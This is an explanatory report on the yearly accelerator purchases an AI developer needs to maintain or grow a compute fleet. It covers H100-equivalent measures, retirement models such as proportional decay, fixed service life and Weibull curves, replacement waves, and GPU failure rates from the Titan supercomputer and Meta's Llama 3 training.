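# How much hardware an AI developer must acquire each year to sustain a frontier compute capability

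## Accelerator fleets and the annual build rate

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, train and run those models on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A developer's fleet is the set of accelerators it can use at a given time. Fleets shrink as chips fail, rental contracts end, and older designs become too slow or use too much power to be worth running. A developer must keep adding chips to maintain its computing power, and must add them faster to increase it. The amount it adds per year is its annual build rate.

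The usual unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a GPU released in 2022. If a developer needs one million H100-equivalents and each lasts five years, then in a steady state a fifth of the fleet retires every year. As a first approximation, the developer must therefore add about 200,000 H100-equivalents a year to maintain its capacity.

The five-year lifespan is a guess, however. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chips and computing power behind AI, estimates that Nvidia's AI chips typically last probably three to six years. A three-year lifespan would mean 333,000 replacements a year, and a six-year lifespan 167,000. It is also unclear what should count as the end of a chip's life, since a chip that is no longer used to train the largest models may still run models for users for years.

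Newer chips also provide more computation per dollar. Among chips sold in the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 provided about 2.3 times as much as the H100 and H200, according to Epoch AI. This makes lost capacity cheaper to replace, but it also gives developers a reason to retire working chips early, which raises the number they must replace.

The target fleet also grows beyond one million. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer that quadrupled a fleet of one million H100-equivalents in a year would need three million more for growth alone, fifteen times what it needed for replacement.

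### Measuring computing power

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second. The computation used in a training run is measured in FLOP, and the capacity of a fleet in FLOP/s. The build rate is the FLOP/s that a developer adds per year.

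Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's operations per second, so a fair comparison between chips needs to use the same number format. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, uses 8-bit numbers because the major laboratories now commonly train and run models with them. To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so one million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that do not support 8-bit operations, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses 16-bit performance instead.

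Epoch AI's quarterly sales records give both the number of chips and their total in H100-equivalents. Dividing one by the other yields the rate for each design:

| Accelerator | Designer | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.3 |
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1.0 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| H20 (for the Chinese market) | Nvidia | 0.15 |

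The main weakness of H100-equivalents is that they don't reflect differences in memory. The H100 and H200 share a row and count as identical because they contain the same processor. But the H200 has six stacks of fast memory to the H100's five, and its memory is of a more advanced type. According to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, this makes the H200 better at inference, the running of a finished model.

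For every word it produces, a model must read its stored parameters and its record of the conversation so far. If memory delivers them too slowly, the processor sits idle. Large models also run across many chips that must exchange intermediate results, so the connections between chips can limit speed. The H100-equivalent accounts for neither memory nor these connections.

Jason Li of Epoch AI has measured how much this omission matters. His Inference Performance Index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, with a long context already in memory and a short new input each time. Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) that the total capacity of the world's chips grew 4.6 times on this index over a year, while their capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. According to a Russian account of the study, *Совокупная мощность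 ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), this growth occurred between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and one GB300 equals eight H200s on the index.

The average H100-equivalent became about 1.8 times as useful for agentic inference within a year (4.6 divided by 2.6). A developer whose mix of chips changed in step with the world's could thus have kept its fleet at one million H100-equivalents and still served far more users. However, the index does not account for the maturity of a chip's software, and in a check with the model Kimi K3 the GB300 reached only about half of its calculated throughput. H100-equivalents are the practical unit for a build rate because estimates of whole fleets exist mainly in that unit, but they do not measure service to users.

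### The fleet as a stock

In economic terms, the fleet is a stock, a quantity that exists at one moment, while additions and retirements are flows, quantities that pass in or out over a period. If the two flows are equal, the fleet stays the same size. The retirement rate, δ, is the fraction of the fleet that leaves each year, one fifth in the example above.

An AI developer divides its chips among training new models, running smaller experiments to test research ideas, and running models for customers (inference). Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between inference and R&D. In 2024 the R&D share was larger, and most of it went to experiments rather than final training runs.

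Training and inference compete for the same chips, so a surge in customer demand can reduce a developer's research capacity even if the fleet doesn't shrink. "Frontier compute capability" can mean the whole fleet or only the chips suited to the largest training runs. TheSECOND group loses chips sooner, because older accelerators often move from training to inference, where they remain useful.

Developers can buy or rent accelerators, and renting is more common among the best-known ones. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, so the chips stay in its fleet for several years,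 according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

A chip on a long contract counts toward a developer's fleet much as a purchased chip does. It enters the stock when the contract begins and leaves when the contract ends, unless the developer renews. But if the chip becomes obsolete early, the developer bears the loss only until the contract ends, by continuing to pay the agreed price. After that, the chip's owner bears the loss.

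Renting also lets a developer's fleet grow or shrink without any new chips being made. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, a rival developer now part of SpaceX, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The deal enlarged Anthropic's fleet by as much as eighteen months of replacement purchases would in the example above, shrank xAI's by the same amount, and left the world's total unchanged. Google DeepMind can gain or lose chips similarly, since its parent company owns the hardware and divides it among the laboratory, cloud customers and other businesses.

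### How much computing power exists

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that chip designers had sold more than 15 million H100-equivalents in total. By May, Epoch AI had included later sales and put the total at about 20 million for the end of 2025. It estimated about 12 million for mid-2025, and multiplying that by Li's growth factor of 2.6 gives roughly 31 million by mid-2026.

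Not all of these chips were running, because sales figures count delivered accelerators, which may take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI estimated an operating total of 16 million at the end of 2025, assuming a lag of one quarter. A two-quarter lag would have lowered the estimate to 12 million. With a one-quarter lag and steady growth, roughly 24 million H100-equivalents would be operating in mid-2026.

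Sales of AI computing power have grown about as fast as the installed total. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). Growth was closer to sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 met the first wave of demand after ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs to Google, by contrast, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to about 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

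Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but this has little effect on the worldwide total so far. Its records show that Nvidia and Google sold about 650,000 H100-equivalents from the start of 2022 to the middle of 2023. Retiring all of them after three years would lower the mid-2026 total of 31 million by only about 2%. Around 19 million of that total had been sold within the previous year. Retirements will matter more if growth slows, because the many chips sold within one year will also need replacing within a few years of one another.

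These figures rest largely on one organisation's work, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Chip designers do not consistently publish their sales, and most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual chips span a factor of about two. The estimates are firmest for Nvidia, which has disclosed shipments of its recent generations, and weakest for Amazon's Trainium.

### The reference fleet

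The worked examples in the following sections all use a hypothetical reference fleet of one million H100-equivalents. It could consist of a million H100s or about 435,000 TPU v7s. Epoch AI estimates that this much computing power could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

A fleet of one million is close to what the leading developers had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimates for that date are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The estimates are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, whose 90% interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The largest fleets have since grown well beyond one million. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to end the year with about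 four times the computing power they had at its start. A fleet four times as large with the same service life needs four times as many replacement purchases to maintain its size.

### Who uses these estimates

Computing power limits how many models AI developers can train and how many copies they can run, so forecasters of AI progress need to know how much will exist. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI development, projects that the world's stock will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. This rate combines better chips (a factor of 1.35 a year) with greater production (1.65). Working back from the 2027 figure at the same rate gives about 30 million for mid-2026, close to the 31 million implied by Epoch AI's data.

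Investors care about the same quantities because chips and computing time make up most of AI companies' spending, 54% to 62% at the leading companies for which breakdowns exist, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a company stopped growing, the amount of this spending that continued would depend on how long its accelerators last.

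Governments restrict chip exports to limit the size of another country's fleet. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. About 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Part of this was smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chips already in the country keep working after imports stop. If each lasts five years, a stock of 660,000 shrinks by about 132,000 a year, so even a complete end to smuggling would take years to have its full effect.

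## The purchases that hold or grow a fleet

A developer's build rate depends on the size of its fleet, how fast the fleet should grow, and how its chips retire. Let K stand for the size of the fleet in H100-equivalents and B for the build rate in H100-equivalents per year. Then

change in K per year = B − retirements per year

A developer knows K and chooses how fast to change it. Retirements are harder to predict, because they depend on when the developer bought its chips and how long each one lasts. Two simple models of retirement give the same build rate for a fleet of constant size, but rates that differ by about a fifth for a fleet that grows by a factor of 2.3 each year.

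### Proportional decay

The simplest model holds the retirement rate, δ, constant whatever the age of the chips. Retirements then equal δK and

dK/dt = B − δK

where dK/dt is the speed at which K changes. Epoch AI uses this equation in *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how investment in AI and the automation of work affect each other. The stock in the simulation is the computing capacity of a whole economy, and the additions equal the money invested in hardware multiplied by the computing capacity that a dollar buys. The same equation works for one developer's fleet. Epoch AI sets δ at about 30% a year, a figure that comes from a study of GPUs in an older supercomputer, Titan.

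If the fleet stays the same size, dK/dt is zero and B = δK. With δ at 30% a year, the reference fleet needs 300,000 replacements a year, rather than the 200,000 it would need at 20%.

Now suppose that the fleet grows at a continuous rate g, which means that dK/dt = gK. Substituting this into the equation gives

B = (δ + g)K

Replacement purchases are δK, growth purchases are gK, and replacement makes up δ/(δ + g) of the total.

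The continuous rate g is lower than the growth over a full year because additions compound. A fleet that multiplies by m in a year has g = ln m, so a fleet that multiplies by 2.3 has g = ln 2.3, or 0.833. If δ is 0.2, the reference fleet then needs 1.033 million H100-equivalents a year, and 19% of them are replacements.

The formula also works in reverse. Statisticians who know a country's investment, but lack records long enough to add up its capital, can estimate the stock as K = B/(δ + g). *Measuring Capital* (2009), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's manual for national statistical offices, gives this method. An outside observer could estimate a developer's fleet from its purchases in the same way. According to the manual, when purchases grow at a steady rate, the stock grows at that rate too, whatever the value of δ. A wrong δ therefore distorts the estimated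 size of a fleet much more than its estimated growth.

GATE has a second equation for effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by software efficiency. Better software makes every installed chip more useful, while better hardware helps only through newly purchased chips. If software efficiency improves at a continuous rate s, a developer that wants its effective compute to grow at rate g needs only

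B = (δ + g − s)K

Software progress thus offsets retirement one for one. If the two rates are equal (s = δ), a developer that buys nothing keeps its effective compute constant while its physical fleet shrinks. In GATE, rapid expansion is also disproportionately expensive, but this raises the cost of the purchases, not the number required.

### Fixed service life

Under proportional decay with δ at 0.2, the average chip lasts 1/δ, or five years, but 18% of the chips installed in the same period retire within a year. After five years 37% are still running, and after ten years 14%.

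The fixed-life model makes the opposite assumption, that every chip serves exactly L years and then retires. The fleet today consists of everything the developer bought in the last L years. If purchases have grown at rate g throughout, those made a years ago were smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−ga). Adding them up from age zero to age L gives

K = B(1 − e^(−gL))/g

and solving for the build rate gives

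B = gK/(1 − e^(−gL))

The chips retired today were bought L years ago, when purchases were B × e^(−gL). Replacement therefore makes up a share e^(−gL) of today's purchases, or 1/m^L, where m is the yearly multiple by which purchases grow. If purchases grow 2.3-fold a year and L is five years, they grow 64-fold over that time, so the developer retires one chip for every 64 it buys, and replacement makes up 1.6% of purchases.

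When growth is slow, 1 − e^(−gL) is close to gL, and the formula reduces to B = K/L. The earlier estimate of 200,000 chips a year for a five-year life used this simpler formula.

The values of L used here match real practice. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on running language models on second-hand chips, reports that many data-centre GPUs are replaced with newer products about every three years. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the French supercomputer Jean Zay uses its GPUs intensively for five to six years. The table shows yearly purchases for the reference fleet, with each replacement share in brackets.

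| Average service life | Constant size | Growing 2.3 times a year, fixed life | Growing 2.3 times a year, proportional decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 333,000 | 907,000 (8.2%) | 1,166,000 (29%) |
| 5 years | 200,000 | 846,000 (1.6%) | 1,033,000 (19%) |
| 6 years | 167,000 | 839,000 (0.7%) | 1,000,000 (17%) |

Service life affects purchases most when a fleet isn't growing. Extending it from three years to six halves the purchases needed to keep a fleet the same size. For a fleet that grows 2.3-fold each year, the same change lowers purchases by 8% with fixed lives and by 14% with proportional decay. So a fast-growing developer can be quite wrong about how long its chips last and still buy about the right number.

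### Why growth separates the two models

When a fleet stays the same size, only the average service life matters. A hotel that admits 200 guests a day for an average of five nights has 1,000 guests on a typical night, whether every guest stays exactly five nights or some stay one and others ten. Likewise, a developer that adds 200,000 chips a year with an average life of five years has a fleet of one million under either model.

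Growth breaks this equality because most chips in a growing fleet are young, and the models retire young chips at different rates. Under proportional decay, a new chip is as likely to retire as an old one, so the fleet loses 20% of its chips a year however young it is. Under a fixed life, no chip retires before it is five years old. In a fleet that grows 2.3-fold a year, few chips are close to that age, so retirements amount to only 1.3% of the fleet per year. Proportional decay also keeps some chips running for ten years or more, which balances the early losses in a constant fleet, but a growing fleet has too few old chips for this to matter.

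### Survival curves

Real chips follow neither model exactly. Some fail early, and others run for years after most of their cohort has gone. The general method uses a survival curve, S(a), which gives the fraction of a cohort still in service at age a. The fleet is then the sum of all past purchases, each multiplied by the fraction that survives:

K(t) = ∫ B(t − a) S(a) da

The integral adds up purchases of every age a. Economists call this the perpetual inventory method, and it is the usual way to estimate a country's stock of machines and buildings.

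The OECD manual gives an example with sixteen years of purchases. The latest year's purchases count in full, those from eight years earlier at 84%, from ten years earlier at 50%, and from fifteen years earlier at 0.6%. With these weights, purchases worth about 16,150 currency units at constant prices add up to a stock of about 11,170. A developer could do the same calculation with its purchase records, using H100-equivalents instead of money.

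If purchases have grown steadily at rate g, the integral simplifies and the build rate becomes

B = K / ∫ S(a) e^(−ga) da

Both earlier formulas are special cases. The integral equals 1/(δ + g) when S(a) = e^(−δa), and (1 − e^(−gL))/g when S(a) is one up to age L and zero afterwards. When g is zero, the integral equals the average service life, whatever the shape of the curve.

The OECD considers a fixed life, which it calls "simultaneous exit", inappropriate for a real cohort because overwork, poor maintenance and accidents remove some machines early while others outlast the average. It also rejects a pattern in which a cohort loses equal numbers every year from the start, since owners rarely discard equipment they have just bought. In a more realistic version, these equal losses start later and end sooner, for example between 80% and 120% of the average life. The OECD considers bell-shaped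 patterns more plausible still, with retirements rising to a peak near the average life and then declining.

Robley Winfrey, an engineer in Iowa, collected the evidence for one family of bell-shaped retirement patterns in the 1920s and 1930s. He recorded when assets in 176 industrial groups were retired, including railway sleepers, waterworks boilers and more than 6,000 Ford Model Ts, and found that 18 standard curves described the retirements well. In over half of the groups, most retirements came close together, which is nearer to a fixed life than to proportional decay.

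Another family, the Weibull curves, connects the two simple models directly. Its survival function is

S(a) = e^(−(λa)^α)

where λ sets the time scale and α shows how the risk of retirement changes with age. If α is 1, the risk is constant and the curve is proportional decay with δ = λ. If α is 2, the risk rises in a straight line with age. As α becomes very large, the curve approaches a fixed life. Statistics Netherlands fitted Weibull curves to surveys of discarded equipment and found values of α between 1.14 and 2.84 for computers. The risk of retirement thus rose with age in every case, though in some of them only slightly.

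The next table applies five patterns, each with an average life of five years, to the reference fleet with growth of 2.3 times a year. Without growth, each pattern would require 200,000 purchases a year.

| Retirement pattern | Retired within 2.5 years | Purchases per year | Replacement share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed life of five years | 0% | 846,000 | 1.6% |
| Evenly spread between four and six years | 0% | 848,000 | 1.7% |
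| Winfrey bell curve (type S2) | under 6% | 862,000 | 3.4% |
| Weibull curve with α = 2 | 18% | 899,000 | 7.3% |
| Proportional decay | 39% | 1,033,000 | 19% |

Most of the realistic patterns are much closer to the fixed life than to proportional decay. The Weibull curve, which is in the middle of the Dutch range for computers, requires only 6% more purchases than the fixed life, while proportional decay requires 22% more. Proportional decay therefore probably overstates replacement for a fast-growing fleet, unless many chips leave in their first two years.

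Proportional decay fits chips poorly, although there is a good argument for applying it to the many machines that produce less as they age. The OECD shows that if each machine's output falls in a straight line and the machines in a cohort last for different lengths of time, the cohort's total output falls steeply at first and then levels off. Proportional decay approximates that shape well and makes the calculations much easier. But an accelerator can normally perform as many operations per second in its fourth year as in its first, so a cohort's computing power depends only on how many chips remain in service, and that number usually falls slowly at first.

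Chips can still leave a fleet early for reasons unrelated to wear. A developer that rents chips on contracts of one, three and five years loses some of them after a year even if they work perfectly, so its survival curve is closer to proportional decay. *SSH-Net* (2026) estimates survival curves from failure data for the GPUs of the Titan supercomputer, but these curves describe the time to a chip's first failure, and a chip may return to work after an error.

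The δ in a build-rate formula should cover only what is needed to maintain capacity. A depreciation rate taken from a company's accounts or an economic model can be misleading, because it may include the fall in a chip's market value. According to the OECD, a measure of what it takes to keep productive capacity intact should leave out falls in the price of equipment, while a measure of the owner's wealth may include them. If a chip loses half its resale value but stays in the fleet, the developer doesn't need to replace it.

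Service life is also partly a choice. The OECD's *Service lives and retirement of assets* treats it as an economic concept, which can change while the equipment stays the same. At Jean Zay, GPUs move to less demanding work after five or six years of intensive use, and the life-cycle assessment assumes a total life of ten years. A fleet of one million H100-equivalents needs 167,000 to 200,000 replacements a year if only the intensive years count as service life, and 100,000 if all ten years do.

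### The current pace and the yearly total

For a growing fleet, B is the rate of purchases at one moment rather than a total for the year. The reference fleet, with a fixed five-year life, needs purchases at a rate of 846,000 a year when it reaches one million. If it keeps growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, the rate passes 1.28 million after six months and reaches 1.95 million after twelve.

Total purchases over the next twelve months equal the pace multiplied by (m − 1)/ln m, which is 1.56 when m is 2.3. That is 1.32 million H100-equivalents, of which 1.3 million enlarge the fleet and about 20,000 replace retired chips. Purchases over the previous twelve months, when the fleet grew from 435,000 to one million, were smaller by a factor of 2.3.

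| Model | Total over the previous year | Pace at one million | Total over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed life of five years | 574,000 | 846,000 | 1,321,000 |
| Proportional decay, δ = 0.2 | 701,000 | 1,033,000 | 1,612,000 |

All of these figures could reasonably be called "the annual build rate of a fleet of one million", so an estimate is usable only if it specifies the period it covers. A developer placing orders for next year needs the total over that year. Using the pace instead would leave a developer whose chips have a fixed life about 475,000 H100-equivalents short.

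The retirement rate raises a similar problem because it can be annual or continuous. The OECD's annual formula subtracts δ times the stock at the start of the year and δ/2 times the year's purchases, since new equipment is on average half a year old when the year ends. If δ is 20%, keeping a fleet at one million chips takes about 222,000 purchases a year under this formula and 200,000 under the continuous one. A fleet that loses 20% of its opening stock over a year is losing chips at a continuous rate of 22.3%, because the loss applies to a shrinking number of chips. Anyone borrowing a retirement rate should check which kind it is.

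### The age of a growing fleet

The fixed-life model also gives the age structure of a fleet. If purchases grow steadily, the fraction of the fleet younger than x years is

(1 − e^(−gx))/(1 − e^(−gL))

In a fleet that grows 50% a year and whose chips last six years, 61% of the chips are less than two years old, compared with 33% in a fleet that doesn't grow. The table shows how growth changes the ages of chips in a fleet whose chips last five years.

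| Age of chips | No growth | Growing 1.5 times a year | Growing 2.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 20% | 38% | 57% |
| 1 to 2 years | 20% | 26% | 25% |
| 2 to 3 years | 20% | 17% | 11% |
| 3 to 4 years | 20% | 11% | 5% |
| 4 to 5 years | 20% | 8% | 2% |

The average chip is 1.1 years old in the fastest-growing fleet and 2.5 years old in the fleet that stays the same size. The world's stock looks similarly young, since about 61% of the computing power sold by mid-2026 had been sold within the previous year.

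It is hard to learn how long chips last by watching a growing fleet, because the fleet is young. A developer with very few four-year-old chips has little direct evidence about how chips fare at that age, and a low retirement rate across its whole fleet may mean only that the fleet is new. Following one cohort from installation onwards gives better evidence.

Because the fleet is young, estimates of its size are also less sensitive to assumptions about service life. When Statistics Canada tested its estimates of manufacturing capital, halving the assumed equipment lives lowered the estimated stock by up to 50%, and lengthening them by half raised it by up to 40%. For purchases that grow 2.3-fold a year, halving a five-year life lowers the estimated fleet by only 11%, and lengthening it by half raises it by about 1%. If growth slows, the estimates become much more sensitive.

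### Replacement waves

Rapid growth postpones replacement. If a developer's fleet grows 2.3-fold each year until it reaches one million H100-equivalents, and the developer then keeps it at that size, it buys only replacements from that point on. The number it needs each year depends on its past purchases, as the following table shows for an average hardware life of five years.

| Year after growth stops | Every chip lasts exactly five years | Lives spread evenly from four to six years | Proportional decay |
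|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,000 | 23,000 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 47,000 | 53,000 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 109,000 | 122,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 250,000 | 280,000 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 574,000 | 364,000 | 200,000 |
| 6 | 21,000 | 186,000 | 200,000 |
| 7 | 47,000 | 59,000 | 200,000 |
| 8 | 109,000 | 136,000 | 200,000 |
| 9 | 250,000 | 270,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 574,000 | 319,000 | 200,000 |

If every chip lasts exactly five years, purchases fall 96%, from 574,000 in the last year of growth to 21,000 in the next. Spending on replacement then stays very low for several years. In the fifth year, the developer must replace all the chips it bought in the last year of growth, which make up 57% of its fleet. The pattern repeats every five years because the replacement chips also reach the end of their lives together.

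Spreading the service lives over two years lowers the first peak from 574,000 to 364,000 and the second to 319,000, and raises purchases in the lowest years. With enough variation and enough time, purchases settle at 200,000 a year. Longer lives also help. A Statistics Netherlands study described by the OECD estimated stocks of chemical-industry machinery and found that uneven purchases cause smaller swings in the growth of the stock when service lives are longer.

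Proportional decay does not predict the wave, because it makes retirements depend only on the current size of the fleet. After growth stops, it predicts 200,000 purchases every year. Compared with fixed lives, it overstates replacement by a factor of more than three over the first three years, and understates it by nearly as much in the fifth. The choice of model therefore matters most when growth changes. A forecaster who used proportional decay to predict a developer's spending after a boom would expect moderate, steady spending. If the chips lasted about equally long, that forecast would be too high at first and too low later.

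The fleet also ages quickly once growth stops. In the fixed-life example, 2% of the chips are between four and five years old when growth ends. Four years later, the developer has kept its million H100-equivalents, but 57% of the chips are in that age range.

A slowdown has the same effect, but weaker. If the developer's fleet growth falls from 2.3 times a year to 1.5 times, it buys about 520,000 H100-equivalents over the next year, slightly fewer than the 574,000 it bought the year before, even though the fleet still grows by half. In the fifth year after the slowdown, it needs 2.53 million for growth and 574,000 for replacement, so replacement makes up 18% of purchases. If the fleet had always grown by 1.5 times a year, the share would be 13%.

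Developers can smooth the wave of purchases by retiring some chips early. If the developer in the example bought 200,000 chips a year as soon as growth stopped and kept its fleet at one million, it would buy 600,000 in three years. Only about 176,000 of its chips would reach the end of their lives in that time, so it would have to retire about 424,000 others early. It would then have newer chips and a much smaller peak in purchases in the fifth year. It could also keep some old chips running longer, as Jean Zay's operators do, which would move part of the peak into later years.

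Waves of this kind have already occurred on a smaller scale. *DumpsterCluster* reports that Nvidia's V100, a data-centre GPU released in 2017, became widely available second-hand after several rounds of retirement. Recent purchases could lead to much larger waves. With a five-year life, the roughly 650,000 H100-equivalents that Nvidia and Google sold from the start of 2022 to the middle of 2023 would retire between the start of 2027 and the middle of 2028. The roughly 19 million H100-equivalents sold in the year to mid-2026 would retire in the year to mid-2031, which is about 29 times as many in a shorter period. Replacing them will take a modest share of new production if worldwide sales are still growing quickly by then, but all of it if sales have levelled off at their 2026 rate.

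## How often accelerators break and need replacing

Physical failure sets a minimum for the retirement rate, because a developer must replace accelerators that break. Published estimates of that minimum range from about 0.3% to 30% of chips a year. Much of the gap arises because some researchers count logged errors, others count interruptions that stop a job, and others count replacements. A chip can log thousands of errors and keep working after a restart. Only replacements add to the build rate, and operators rarely publish how many chips they replace.

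### The Titan supercomputer

Much of the public evidence on how GPUs age comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. Titan had 18,688 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine), each with one Nvidia K20X GPU. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyses more than 100,000 GPU-years of data from Titan, where a GPU-year is one GPU in service for one year.

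Titan at first had about one GPU failure a week, against a projected one a day, according to *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018). Failures started to rise in July 2015. In the first two months of 2016, uncorrectable memory errors stopped 47 jobs, compared with 58 in all of 2015. At the peak, Titan was losing 12 nodes a day.

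By late 2016, engineers had traced the failures to a manufacturing fault on the card that carries the GPU, not in the chip itself. Silver sulfide was corroding a resistor on the card, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, a summary of the 2020 study. Heat and heavy use were both associated with more failures. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets from below, and GPUs in the top third of a cabinet survived less often than those in the bottom third, according to survival estimates in *SSH-Net*.

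The laboratory could not replace every card, because Nvidia no longer made the K20X. Instead, Nvidia used the cards' age, position and exposure to heat to predict which would fail next, and at the peak its model identified over 90% of failures. By July 2017 the laboratory had replaced 9,500 GPUs, about half the machine, with cards it had found or Nvidia had newly made.

The table gives yearly rates calculated from Zimmer and colleagues' failure counts. Each rate is the share of the GPUs that would fail in a year if failures continued at the same pace.

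| Titan's GPUs | Failures | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 18,688, first two years | 1 a week | 0.3% |
| All 18,688, as projected | 1 a day | 2% |
| All 18,688, at the peak | 12 a day | 23% |
| 9,500 replacement cards | 1 a day | 4% |
| 9,188 remaining old cards | 5 a day | 20% |

A single machine had rates of 0.3% and 23% within about four years. These figures overstate how many cards needed replacing in quiet periods, because healthy GPUs also have occasional memory errors and staff removed a card only after it had several.

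Neither of the simple retirement models fits this pattern. Proportional decay assumes a constant risk, but Titan's GPUs ran for two and a half years with few failures before the risk rose sharply. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) examines the two main kinds of failure, which were uncorrectable memory errors and lost connections between a GPU and its node's main processor. Lost connections were most common at an age of about 3.5 years. Memory errors peaked twice, once at about the same age, which may mean that they had two separate causes.

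### How Titan became a 30% yearly rate

Epoch AI's *GATE* simulation derives its 30% retirement rate from the average time before a Titan GPU failed, about 2.8 years. It uses the inverse of that average as the yearly failure rate, which gives 36%, so 30% is a loose rounding.

The larger problem is that an average covering only the GPUs that failed leaves out the longest-lived ones. Min and colleagues analysed 19,319 GPUs that the laboratory had installed in Titan before 2016. Of these, 4,220 failed, and the other 15,099 (78%) were still working when last observed. Statisticians call these surviving units censored, because their full lifetimes are unknown.

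The annual failure rate is the number of failures divided by the total running time of all the chips, including the survivors. Suppose a developer installs 1,000 chips that fail at a constant rate of 4% a year. After three years, about 113 have failed, and the 1,000 chips have run for about 2,830 years in total. Dividing 113 by 2,830 gives 4%. The failed chips lasted 1.5 years on average, but that is not the typical life of a chip because it leaves out the chips still running. Treating it as the typical life would imply that two-thirds of the fleet fails every year.

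The same method gives a much lower rate for Titan. The 4,220 failures among its older GPUs, divided by its 100,000 GPU-years, come to about 4% a year. This is approximate because the GPU-years include those of the newer cards, few of which failed.

The laboratory that ran Titan replaced many GPUs before they failed, and a build rate has to include those replacements. Titan had 18,688 GPU slots and used more than 30,000 GPUs in total, so at least 11,300 were replacements, or about 11% a year. Only 19,319 GPUs had been installed before 2016, which implies about 630 replacements in the first three years, or roughly 1% a year. The other 10,700 or so came later, mostly because of the faulty resistor.

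Titan's replacement rate was therefore about a third of GATE's 30% a year, even with the defect included. At GATE's rate, Titan would have lost 15 GPUs a day throughout its life, more than the 12 nodes a day it lost at its worst.

GATE also says that GPUs installed in 2017 often lasted beyond three years. This cannot be right, because Oak Ridge shut Titan down in the summer of 2019. The records do show that few of the newer cards had failed by then. Min and colleagues left these cards out of their model because so few had failed and because Ostrouchov and colleagues had found that the two batches failed through different mechanisms, so pooling them would be misleading.

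GATE describes its 30% rate as covering both wear and obsolescence, but the Titan calculation measures only failures. Developers also retire chips that still work, so obsolescence might justify a rate that high, but showing this would require evidence other than failure data.

Titan is also a poor guide to the chips that developers use today. Its worst failures came from one component on one model of card, the K20X, released in 2012. Later GPUs recover from memory errors that would have halted a K20X. When a row of memory cells goes bad, Nvidia's A100 and H100 can substitute a spare row, and if that fails, they can often end only the affected program and keep running.

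### Faults in newer accelerators

Over 54 days in 2024, Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, according to 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. Meta attributed 148 of these interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory, which is built into the same module.

The 220 GPU and memory faults over 54 days equal 1.34% of the number of chips, a rate of about 9% a year. Random variation in a count of 220 would only move the annual rate to between about 8% and 10%.

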